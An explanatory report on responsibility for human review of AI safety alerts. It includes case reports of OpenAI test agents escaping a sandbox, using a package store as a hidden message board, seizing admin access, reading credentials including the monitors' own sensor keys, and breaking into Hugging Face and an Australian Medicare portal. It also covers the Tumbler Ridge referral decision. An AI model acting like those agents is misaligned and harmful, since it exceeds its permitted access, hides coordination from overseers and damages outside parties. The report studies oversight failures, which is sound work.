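# Who is responsible when people review AI safety alerts

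## How an AI safety alert reaches a human decision

An AI safety alert is a notice, usually automatic, that an AI system may be behaving dangerously or that a person may be using one to prepare harm. Companies that build large AI systems run software that monitors for both. Usually, a person then reads the alert and decides whether to dismiss it, stop the activity, hand the case to someone more senior, or tell someone outside the company, such as the police. That person may be working at night, from a written rule that does not quite fit the case. This raises the questions of who is responsible for the decision and whether the law protects someone who made it honestly but got it wrong.

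### Agent alerts and user alerts

An agent alert concerns the actions of an agent, an AI model that carries out a task on a computer by running programs, opening files and sending requests over a network. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a port sweep (a search across machines for network connections that will accept traffic) inside the company's research systems. Responders traced the sweep to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI described the episode in its technical report on a later break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

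A user alert concerns what a person said to an AI system or sought from it. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) gives an example from Florida. According to an arrest report, the safety systems around Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, flagged a woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office, human review followed, and then the police became involved. Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

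Mistakes in handling agent alerts and user alerts harm different people. A company that halts its own agent for no reason loses computing time and perhaps a researcher's goodwill, while one that wrongly reports a user sends police to somebody's door. The outside party in an agent alert is usually the owner of whatever system the agent touched, and in a user alert it is usually the police. Passing information about a case to the police or another outside body is called a referral. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but the company gave no baseline. Without the number of alerts that reviewers read and dismissed, readers can't tell whether the company was cautious or eager in making referrals.

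### One alert, followed upward

In an invented example, a software company sets an agent to repair faulty code overnight in a sandbox, where it is allowed to connect to only one internal server. At 02:10 a monitor, a program that checks the agent's commands and network traffic, records a request to an outside address and a reply. It raises a medium-severity alert for a possible boundary violation. The monitor has no record of what anyone permitted the agent to do, so a connection that a researcher approved the day before would look the same in the log as an escape.

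The alert goes to the front-line reviewer, the first person to examine it. This may be an on-call security engineer for an agent alert, or a trained reader of conversations for a user alert. The engineer in this case can read every command and sees that the agent logged in to the outside address with a password. She cannot tell where the password came from, who owns the address, or whether other agents have done the same thing this week, and the researcher who set up the run is asleep.

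The reviewer could dismiss the alert as a false alarm, contain the activity by pausing the run, which would lose the night's work, or pass the case up. (With a user alert, containing the activity would mean suspending the account.) She could also write to the owner of the outside address, though her employer has never authorized her to. Her written instruction is to pause any run that poses "an imminent risk to outside systems". One login does not look like an imminent risk to her, so she leaves the agent running and passes the case up with a two-line summary.

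At 02:50 the escalation officer takes over the case. An escalation officer is the person or team that receives cases from the front line and can order stronger action. This one can search old alerts, and he finds two similar ones from the same week that other engineers dismissed. He wakes the researcher, who confirms that nobody approved outside access. The address turns out to belong to a small payroll firm. He could dismiss the case if the researcher had a good explanation, but she has none, so he pauses the run at 03:25. He has only the summary to work from, and he won't learn that the agent began copying the payroll firm's files at 02:20 until he opens the log.

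To decide whether to call the payroll firm, the officer consults the written criteria. These come from central policy, the group that writes the rules, sets thresholds and settles exceptions, and that includes legal staff and executives. (A threshold is the level of evidence or probability at which a rule calls for action.) At OpenAI, integrity and safety teams revise the policies, and OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists legal requirements, the severity of a violation and past violations among the factors in enforcement. In the invented company, central policy wrote its criteria months ago, knowing nothing of this agent, and in an ordinary week its members see totals rather than individual alerts. The criteria allow only the legal team to contact outside firms, so the officer refers that question to them too, and at 09:00 a lawyer approves the call. She could have refused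 it or ordered every similar run to stop. She knows the contracts and the legal exposure, but she knows the log only through the officer's account of what the engineer reported.

Each handover in this example adds context but loses detail. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the responders to the June alert found that agents were using a store of software packages as an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, more than a week later neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' messages was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A dismissal loses more than a summary does, because a case that the front line closes normally goes no higher. The escalation officer in the example found the two earlier alerts only because he looked for them.

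Companies staff these levels differently. OpenAI's published process for user alerts roughly follows them, with trained reviewers first and a deeper investigation for a limited set of serious cases. In a small team, one person may fill two levels. The engineer on call at a start-up may also be its escalation officer, or the founder who wrote the criteria may also read the alerts. Less detail is then lost between levels, but no second person reviews the alert.

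### Authority, accountability and liability

Seventy-five minutes passed between the alert and the pause. "Responsible" has at least three meanings, and who was responsible for this delay depends on which one is meant.

One meaning is authority to decide. A person has a decision right when the organisation recognises their power to take a given step, such as stopping a test or contacting the police. The engineer and the escalation officer each had the right to pause the run, but neither had the right to call the payroll firm. Real organisations do not always define these rights so clearly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for incidents of this kind, including who could pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The promise suggests that the earlier allocation left room for doubt, though OpenAI did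 not write that its staff had been unsure who could do what in June and July.

A responder can have the right to stop an experiment without having a duty to stop it. Under OpenAI's newer arrangements, the most severe alerts summon responders who can choose to end the experiment. If they and the other teams on call cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. When stopping is optional, the responder has to make the judgement and probably takes the blame if it is wrong. The 30-minute rule shifts some of that judgement and blame to whoever wrote it.

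Accountability, as distinct from authority, means having to answer to the employer afterwards, in a review, a reprimand or a dismissal. In the invented case, the engineer's manager will ask her why she let the agent run, but he is less likely to ask the policy group why it never defined "imminent". Employees can also lose their jobs for taking a step that the employer says they had no right to take, most obviously telling an outsider. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 after they had been in contact with an outside researcher. OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They did not review alerts, so the case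 is only indirect evidence about reviewers, but a reviewer considering a call to an outsider would have reason to think of it.

Legal liability is owed to other people. If the payroll firm loses customers and claims compensation, it will probably pursue the software company, which ran the agent and has the money. Whether the firm could also sue the engineer personally depends on local law, as does any defence of good faith, which broadly means an honest belief in the grounds for one's action. The engineer, who had the authority, could well be reprimanded and the company left to pay the compensation, while the people who chose the word "imminent" hear nothing about it.

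### Three ways an instruction leaves a case open

An instruction is ambiguous when it does not settle the case at hand, often because a word is vague. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. That wording would be hard to apply to a case at Anthropic described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. On 24 November 2026, a man in South Korea told Claude that he would visit Anthropic's Californian headquarters and blow it up, and that he would send explosives as cargo. He named a target and a method, but he was overseas and the account mentions no date for an attack. The threat probably isn't imminent if the word means within hours, but it is if the word means that nothing more than a plane ticket or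 a parcel stands in the way. Anthropic forwarded the messages to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. On 2 December, Korean police searched the man's flat, found no explosives and concluded that there was no immediate danger. He reportedly told them that he had been joking.

The empty flat does not show that the referral was wrong, because whoever made it could not see inside. Anthropic's privacy policy allows emergency disclosure when the company reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent death or serious physical harm, but Anthropic has not explained which criteria it applied here, so outsiders cannot check the decision against them.

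OpenAI deliberately keeps its referral criteria flexible, on the ground that a user planning violence may never state the target, means and timing in a chat. That is a sensible reason, since a checklist that required all three would miss people who left one out. But it also means that two careful reviewers can follow the criteria and reach different decisions about the same conversation. In December 2026, a group that included 21 American prosecuting attorneys wrote to AI companies about chatbots and shootings, according to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. The group complained that OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use" was vague and did not mention firearms, and that the company had no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI has publicly said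 that it does notify the police, which seems to conflict with the last complaint, but both can be true if notification depends on a judgement that the criteria leave open.

OpenAI's pause rule specifies thirty minutes, but the number helps less than one might hope. The rule also depends on what responders can "conclusively" determine, and two responders may disagree about that.

A precise rule can still fail if its drafters did not foresee the case. Researchers at OpenAI had given agents a shared password to the package store so that they could fetch software. In May 2026 the agents began using it to leave one another notes there, turning the store into a message board. A rule against unauthorised access would not have covered this, because the agents' access was authorised, and a rule against harmful output would not obviously have applied to a note asking for a missing file. OpenAI later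 conceded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. Defining those categories more precisely would not have helped. When no rule covers a case, a reviewer needs permission to act anyway, or a colleague available at any hour who has that permission.

Rules can also conflict. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, but it also asks them to judge a flagged conversation in context, including relevant patterns of behaviour over time. A reviewer might see one angry message from a man about his former employer. Reading a year of his chats might show whether he means it, but would also reveal his medical worries and details of his marriage to her, a stranger. OpenAI writes that it will prioritise safety while balancing privacy and other civil liberties, which acknowledges the conflict but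 doesn't tell her how many months of chats to read. The lawyer in the invented case could face a similar conflict between a rule to warn affected firms promptly and a rule to keep unreleased models secret. Only someone with authority over both rules can rank them, so central policymakers tend to settle these conflicts, while front-line reviewers usually decide what a vague word means in practice.

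### The evidence available

The evidence on how people handle these alerts includes reports on particular incidents, companies' accounts of their own procedures, theoretical work on thresholds and blame, experiments and field studies with people who review alerts, and legal texts. The company documents give the closest view of the reviewers, but the companies are interested parties. OpenAI's incident report, for example, is unusually frank about the advice of 27 June, but OpenAI chose what to include.

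Outside observers are starting to get access, but with conditions. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of them, Apollo Research, as saying that it can publish findings based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI attests to them or there is independent proof. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took part in an earlier pilot and said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times. A condition like Apollo's most restricts evidence of what a reviewer understood when handling an alert, because often the only source is the reviewer's memory.

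OpenAI plans to publish more figures in its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026, and then to report twice a year with anonymised examples, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. The examples will probably show what reviewers decided more clearly than how they decided it. The company's community-safety statement doesn't include how many alerts one person reads in a shift, how often two reviewers disagree about the same conversation, or how many dismissed cases later turned out to be dangerous. Until someone publishes such numbers, part of the case for any division of responsibility has to rest on evidence about people who review alerts in other fields, and on a judgement about how similar their jobs are to this one.

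## Case report: agent alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI staff had come across the agents misbehaving three times in the previous six weeks. The fullest account of the staff's response is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. It runs to more than 30 pages, but only a few sentences cover decisions made by people.

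### Late May: a team sees agents breaking the rules

According to OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the report, the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents for many of that spring's training runs. Around 26 May, "an internal team" saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI has not named the team, explained whether a monitor or a researcher spotted the activity, or described what the team did next.

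That makes it hard to place the team at any level. Its members may not have been reviewers. Researchers watching their own training run could easily take an agent's trick for a curiosity, or for a fault to fix later, and OpenAI has not disclosed any instruction that told them to report it. Internet traffic alone would not have looked wrong, because some runs were allowed to use the web through a controlled channel. OpenAI described what the team saw as "disallowed" in August, but this does not prove that the team recognized it as disallowed in May.

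Whatever the team concluded, the news did not reach the people who led the incident response in July. Meanwhile, the behaviour continued. OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching outside addresses again on 4 June, and by 17 June they were exchanging messages on a second copy of the package store.

### 27 June: the on-call staff let the test run on

A month after the sighting, an alert came in about a port sweep, and the responders who investigated it learned much that was not in the alert. The sweep came from a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents in the test were using the package store as a pivot (a machine from which an intruder reaches other parts of a network) as well as a message board. The on-call staff knew this and still advised that the run could continue.

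This decision looks the worst in retrospect, but it is easy to imagine making it. ExploitGym tests how well agents can attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Searching for open connections is roughly what one would expect an agent to do in a hacking test. A responder checking whether the sweep came from an intruder or a test would have been reassured to learn that it came from a test. But the test gave each agent its own target, and the package store was not one of the targets. It belonged to the research systems that OpenAI relied on for other work.

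The responders also seem to have missed the most serious fact, which was that agents had gained administrator control of the package store on the evening before the alert and created two accounts for themselves. OpenAI writes that responders found evidence of it "this time", meaning on 5 July, which implies they had not found it on 27 June. It is unknown whether they looked for it then.

The word "advised" leaves open who made the decision. The front-line on-call staff may have been advising a test owner or shift leader who had the authority to stop the run, or they may have made the decision themselves. OpenAI has not published the instruction they were working from or what they wrote down afterwards. Their findings about the message board did not reach the incident leaders.

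Stopping the run would have cut short the agents' later activity on the package store, where they were executing their own commands by 29 June. It is less clear whether stopping it would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion in July, because the model behind it had already done some of its training while the message board was available, and it got out through a different weakness from the one agents exploited in June.

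### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

The agents' traffic took down the package store late on 4 July. Monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found the unauthorised administrator account and signs that someone could run commands on the server. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software, and let cyber tests resume on 7 July.

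The repair was fast but lasted less than two days. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

By this point the case had reached people senior to the on-call staff, but they had not received everything the on-call staff knew. In OpenAI's words, the board and its significance were then "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Leaders who knew only that something had compromised a server would want the hole closed. If they had known that agents had been sharing methods on the board for seven weeks, they would also have had to ask whether the agents would look for another hole, since repairing a server does not change what a model has learned in training. The rebuild cleared the board as a side effect. The old messages survived in the stored copy, but nobody was likely to come across them by accident.

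OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart, or whether any rule set conditions for it.

### 19 and 20 July: the link to Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts linked to the package store. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, as they had in June, and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. As Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

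Nobody at OpenAI connected any of this with Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its investigation. OpenAI does not say whether anyone could have made the connection on 17 July, when the two companies were already in contact but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

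On 19 July, responders began stopping runs on internal evidence alone, before they knew of any victim outside the company. Somebody on duty must have had the authority to stop ExploitGym, or been able to reach someone who did within a few hours. This makes it less likely that staff let the run continue on 27 June because nobody had the authority to end it, though the company may have assigned that authority between the two dates. More probably, staff did not think what they saw in June was serious enough to stop the run.

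### Front-line error, missing criteria or unclear ownership

Some security practitioners blame the responders. Jake Williams, who is on the advisory faculty of the cybersecurity research firm IANS, does so in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). He argues that the security team clearly knew its agents were exploiting the package store and still did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". The charge is more convincing for early July than for 27 June, because by 6 July the responders had proof of a full compromise and knew that the agents had singled out this server. Closer monitoring would have been easy and obvious by then.

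Individual carelessness is a weak explanation for the whole case, though. A team in May, on-call staff in June and incident leaders in July all saw some part of the same behaviour, and none of them treated it as a reason to keep the agents switched off. OpenAI names nobody, so the three groups may have included some of the same people, but it would still be odd if they had all been careless in the same way.

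IANS also recommends that companies define when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, with thresholds for actions such as scanning and unauthorised access. OpenAI's plan of action promised such triggers, and gave unauthorised coordination between agents as an example. This suggests that no such trigger existed in June, although companies also rewrite rules after an accident because people ignored the existing ones. If a rule had required the on-call staff to stop any test in which isolated agents were communicating, they would have had little to decide on 27 June. Without one, they had to judge for themselves whether a message board was dangerous in a test meant to produce strange behaviour.

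Unclear ownership may explain why the information was not passed on. Missing criteria explain this less well, because a person can decide not to stop a test and still tell a colleague about it. Security staff look for intruders, and alignment researchers study whether models do what their developers intend. The message board did not clearly belong to either group, and an engineer on call at a weekend (27 June was a Saturday) may not have known which researcher to tell. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can require several specialist teams, and that it needs clear ownership of these concerns. In the blog post, the company goes further than the report does and admits that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident.

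The June responders' record would probably settle much of this, but OpenAI has not published it. If the responders described the message board and rated it harmless, either the criteria or the judgement of whoever applied them was at fault. If they described the board and nobody followed up, ownership was at fault. If they left the board out, they failed to report something they knew. From what OpenAI has published, missing criteria seem the most likely reason for the advice on 27 June, and unclear ownership seems the most likely reason that the leaders did not know about the board eight days later.

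### OpenAI's appeal to hindsight

OpenAI published two versions of its reply to such criticism on the same day. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have triggered" one. By writing "should", OpenAI concedes that it fell short of a standard, not only that things might have gone differently. OpenAI has not explained the difference, and press coverage has blurred it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quoted "could", as did Axios, whereas IANS quoted "should" and attributed it to the report.

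The company had reason to choose its words carefully, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week, according to Axios, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. California has since sued. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. If a court accepted that, the main fault would lie with the people who approved the tests and their safeguards, rather than with whoever was on call.

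The June responders knew on the day that agents meant to work in isolation were passing messages and moving through the network, so they could see that something was already wrong. In fairness, they could not easily have known how much harm would follow. OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the responders had no earlier example to compare theirs with. Knowing the outcome also makes one port sweep stand out from everything else they saw that week, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts they handled.

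OpenAI has also argued that it would now catch such an incident sooner. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how the company replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and it tested only detection. Forlini is right to call the monitoring inadequate in the days around the intrusion, when the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. But on 27 June an alert did fire, and the people who investigated it understood much of what they were looking at, so a better monitor would have left them with the same decision to make.

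### How far outsiders could check the account

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is about the agents. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, which includes the June alert, but nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They therefore neither criticised nor cleared the people who handled the alerts.

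METR writes that the investigators knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though the investigators stand by their conclusions. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) complained that OpenAI had missed multiple chances to spot the activity. They found the limits of the outside investigation more frightening than the new details about the agents.

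OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of what people did. Some of its account deserves trust, because Hugging Face's own findings support what it says about 20 July, and a company has little motive to invent the advice of 27 June, which embarrasses it. Server logs can show to the minute when an agent acted, but not what an engineer thought, whom she told, or whether a colleague disagreed with her. The timeline at the end of the technical report is similarly uneven. It gives exact times for dozens of agent actions and for the responders' main moves on 5 and 19 July, but it has no entry for the alert of 27 June or for what the team saw in late May.

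A company's account also tends to treat its staff as if they all knew the same things, and readers then do the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. One team knew this, but the incident leaders apparently did not know about the message board even in July. Who is responsible depends on that difference in knowledge.

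OpenAI wrote in August that it was still separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. It does not appear to have published the findings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new containment for training runs and a safety review before each stage of a model's development, but these are arrangements for the future. The outside assessors who began work that month are unlikely to examine OpenAI's past response, because their first assessments concern models and safeguards, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. The kind of inquiry METR has called for might not examine it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions for such an inquiry are what motives drove the agents and how training produced them, so someone would still have to interview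 the engineers about the response.

### The Medicare portal: 29 days before a warning

The search of old records after the Hugging Face incident uncovered a separate intrusion in Australia. In the early hours of 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

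In this case, a security team, rather than a lone on-call shift, recognised and documented the problem. It did so three weeks after OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the company already knew that such a danger was possible. Even so, at least 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. In the middle of that period, OpenAI published its technical report, which promised to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties.

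OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information". Asked why nobody had gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

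These answers reveal more about how people reasoned than anything in the technical report, though they come from an executive speaking for colleagues he did not name. They also support the explanation that staff lacked clear criteria. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary actions, which implies that staff had no settled rule on how much they needed to know before warning a victim. He also said the company would welcome mandatory reporting. Waiting for more facts is sensible when a false report would do serious harm. In this case, a premature email would have taken Services Australia a few hours to check, while the delay left a weakness open in a government website.

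The choice of address caused further delay. Services Australia's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The warning had to pass up through a second organisation, starting with front-line staff who had no way of knowing how serious it was. Until OpenAI sent the email, only people at the company could have raised the alarm. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that without the email, the breach might never have come to light.

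## Case report: the account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI took weeks to warn Services Australia. In an earlier case, it considered warning the police and decided against it. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself.

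Accounts of the decision come from OpenAI, newspaper reports that rely on unnamed staff, and lawsuits that have not reached trial. They agree that OpenAI did not tell the police before the shooting, but differ on who made that choice and why.

### What OpenAI admits

After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. In a follow-up letter on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI shut the account down but did not refer it because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

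O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary does not explain why the system missed her. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company held the user's name, email address and internet addresses for both accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. If that is right, OpenAI may have had enough information to connect the accounts much earlier.

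OpenAI has also admitted in an email that it considered a referral (Vancouver Sun, 2026, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*). In the same article, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, confirmed that the company contacted police after the shooting. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the townspeople that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

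Mother Jones (2026) wrote that month that OpenAI had confirmed the sequence of events first reported in the press: the flag, the review, the ban and the decision not to refer. But O'Leary doesn't mention any disagreement among staff in her letter, and her "we" could mean a single person who reviewed conversations or the chief executive.

### The debate among staff

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made the disagreement public. Its unnamed sources said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some read the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

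The word "some" implies that others in the debate disagreed or were unsure. Nobody has published how the dozen were divided.

The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Two people could have reviewed the conversations and a dozen could have discussed the result, so the two numbers are compatible. It would be useful to know whether the other ten had read the chats, in which case the leaders were choosing between two informed opinions, or only a summary, in which case the people with the most detail lost the argument to people with less.

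It is also unclear whether the reviewers needed the leaders' permission. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that its human reviewers can refer a conversation to the police when they find an imminent risk of serious physical harm. If reviewers had that authority in June 2025, anyone who believed the risk was imminent could have made the referral without persuading the leaders. The reviewers reportedly went to the leaders, which suggests that they could only recommend a referral, or that they thought the threat was credible but doubted that it was imminent. The review stages that OpenAI published in April 2026 don't establish what its practice was ten months earlier.

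In the Journal's account, the leaders decided not to alert the authorities, over the objections of some of the staff. Retellings have blurred who made that decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez, summarising the Journal's report, writes that the group of staffers debated the matter and "ultimately decided not to" alert the authorities.

### Who overruled whom

On 2 September 2026, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco federal court. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, public policy and political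 relationships, then overruled the investigators. One complaint, from teacher Deidre Rushlow, alleges that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone in his chain of command made the decision, and that Altman ratified it.

In complaints quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company either ignored the risk of deaths or accepted it to protect its brand. Jay Edelson, their lead attorney, told NPR that Lehane, who is not a defendant, was concerned about the political and public relations fallout if the matter became public.

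Rushlow's complaint makes the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but does not know at first hand. This is a normal way to begin a case against a company that holds all the records, but it means the complaint itself is not evidence that Lehane took part.

Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane in any way. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and that they define the standards for referrals and apply them to difficult cases. He also denied that political or public relations factors played any part, or that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety.

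Kwon has an obvious interest in defending the company, but his answer places the decision closer to his own department, where an executive trying to avoid blame would not be expected to put it. In his published remarks, he does not name the person who decided or say whether the investigators recommended a referral. Investigators could have recommended one and lawyers could have refused it, all within the part of the company that Kwon runs, and his statements about Lehane would still be true. He did say that people on these teams know they may have to make a decision they will think about for the rest of their lives. This hints that the teams themselves decide, but he was paying tribute to his staff, so the remark is weak evidence of who signed off in June 2025.

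British Columbia sued on 21 September, alleging that Altman and other leaders had overruled members of the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so its complaint adds no independent support for the claim. It is not clear whether the families' lawyers have their own sources.

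The available evidence makes it fairly likely that some staff wanted to tell the police and that someone senior to them refused. It doesn't show whether that person worked in global affairs, the legal department or the chief executive's office, though internal messages or sworn testimony might.

### "Credible and imminent" applied to the June chats

Whoever made the decision, OpenAI says the case failed a test of being "credible and imminent". Judging that requires knowing what the chats contained, and most of what is public about them comes from one magazine, Mother Jones. *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns, tactics* (2026) draws on three unnamed sources and on material from the shooter's ChatGPT history. After the ban, Van Rootselaar reportedly told ChatGPT from her second account that she had named "a famous real-world mall as the target" and herself as the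 perpetrator, and claimed that the scenario had not been real.

This is her own description of the flagged chats, given afterwards to a chatbot, so it may be incomplete or slanted. Global News also cautioned, in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, that the article does not describe its sources. Readers may soon be able to check her description against the chat logs. On 3 December federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, over OpenAI's objections, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should show what the reviewers could read but won't show what they recommended.

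Suppose her description is accurate and a reviewer takes the test to require a stated target, means and timing. The mall is a target. Guns are a means, though no published account says whether she mentioned a particular gun she could get in June. None of the accounts mentions a date, so the case fails on timing, and a strict reviewer might fail it on means as well.

Now suppose the reviewer is allowed to infer what the user left out. A user who spends several days on gun violence, picks a real place and casts herself as the attacker could well be a credible threat. Whether the threat is imminent then depends on how easily she could carry it out, and OpenAI had no good way of knowing that. The Wall Street Journal reported that the police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting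 in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. A reviewer with all of this information would probably have called the police, but no reviewer had all of it.

A third reviewer might stop at the claim that none of it was real, since many people write violent fiction and some use real places. If "credible" means that the reviewer believes the user intends to act, the same chats would fail that test before this reviewer considered timing.

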